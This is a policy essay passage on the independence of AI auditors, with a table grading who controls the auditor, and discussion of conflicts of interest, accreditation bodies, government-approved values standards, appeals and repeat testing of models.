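Recent research on AI auditing mostly concerns how auditors are appointed and paid. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) criticize professional codes for treating an auditor as either independent or not. They propose grades from 0 to 3 for who controls the auditor. The examples in this table come from the regimes in Europe, New York and Russia.

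| Grade | Auditor | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The company itself | A European provider that assesses its own hiring software |
| 1 | Another team under the same management | A New York employer that used a different department |
| 2 | An outside organisation that the company pays | An ordinary New York bias audit |
| 3 | An organisation that someone else appoints and pays, with enforceable rights of access | Russia's testing institute, under the draft rules |

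According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, most outside audits of algorithms score a 2. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, so more such audits are coming. Each company will presumably choose and pay its own auditor.

Financial auditors also work for the companies they check, and few people think their audits are worthless. A good auditor has a reputation to protect, and it is fair for the company that profits from a product to pay for checking it. But an auditor who fails a client may lose that client, and the temptation to pass it is greater when the criteria are vague, because a lenient reading of "neutral" is hard to prove wrong.

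Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships and that people wait before moving between auditing and the industry, in either direction. They also want standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and urgent work on other ways to pay. One possibility would be for companies to pay into a common fund that assigns the auditors. (Some of the paper's many co-authors work for organisations that test or insure AI systems, and might gain work from its proposals.)

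The proposal also includes an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The government would give final approval to the body's standards. Government approval makes sense for standards on securing a model's files, since the government and the public both want to prevent theft. It would be much less reassuring for standards on ideological neutrality, because an administration could approve whatever standard suited its own views.

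The table has the same gap, because it grades testers on independence from the company but not from the government. Russia's institute gets the highest grade, although the state that pays it also chose the values. The grades do not show whether a tester could safely tell the government that its favourite developer had failed. A values test needs a second grade for independence from the government.

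### Reasons, appeals and repeat tests

Published reasons can be short. An institute could write, for example, that a chatbot failed because it called divorce and reconciliation equally responsible. Other developers would then know what the institute considers a strong family, and citizens could object.

An appeal is more useful if someone new hears it. Applicants refused by a Chinese ethics committee appeal to that same committee, which may catch a misunderstanding but probably not a prejudice. For a model that narrowly fails a test, the simplest appeal would be to have different people regrade the disputed answers. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors in an audit without influencing its conclusions. Factual errors are harder to separate from conclusions when the audit concerns values, because a developer may say that the grader misunderstood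 an answer when the developer actually disagrees with the grader's view of marriage.

Past decisions should guide a delegated body but not bind it forever, since its early decisions may be bad. As the 2012 *Fox* judgment recounts, the Supreme Court held earlier in the litigation between Fox and the FCC that an agency that changes its policy should ordinarily acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it. The agency does not have to prove that the new policy is better. An AI tester could do the same, and apply each new criterion only to models that developers submit after the criterion is public.

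To repeat a test, a second body needs the questions, the model's answers, the grading instructions and access to the same version of the model. It can then regrade the old answers to check the original grading, or ask new questions to see whether the result depended on which questions were chosen. Because New York companies had posted their bias audits, the State Comptroller's staff could recheck them and find potential problems that the city had missed.
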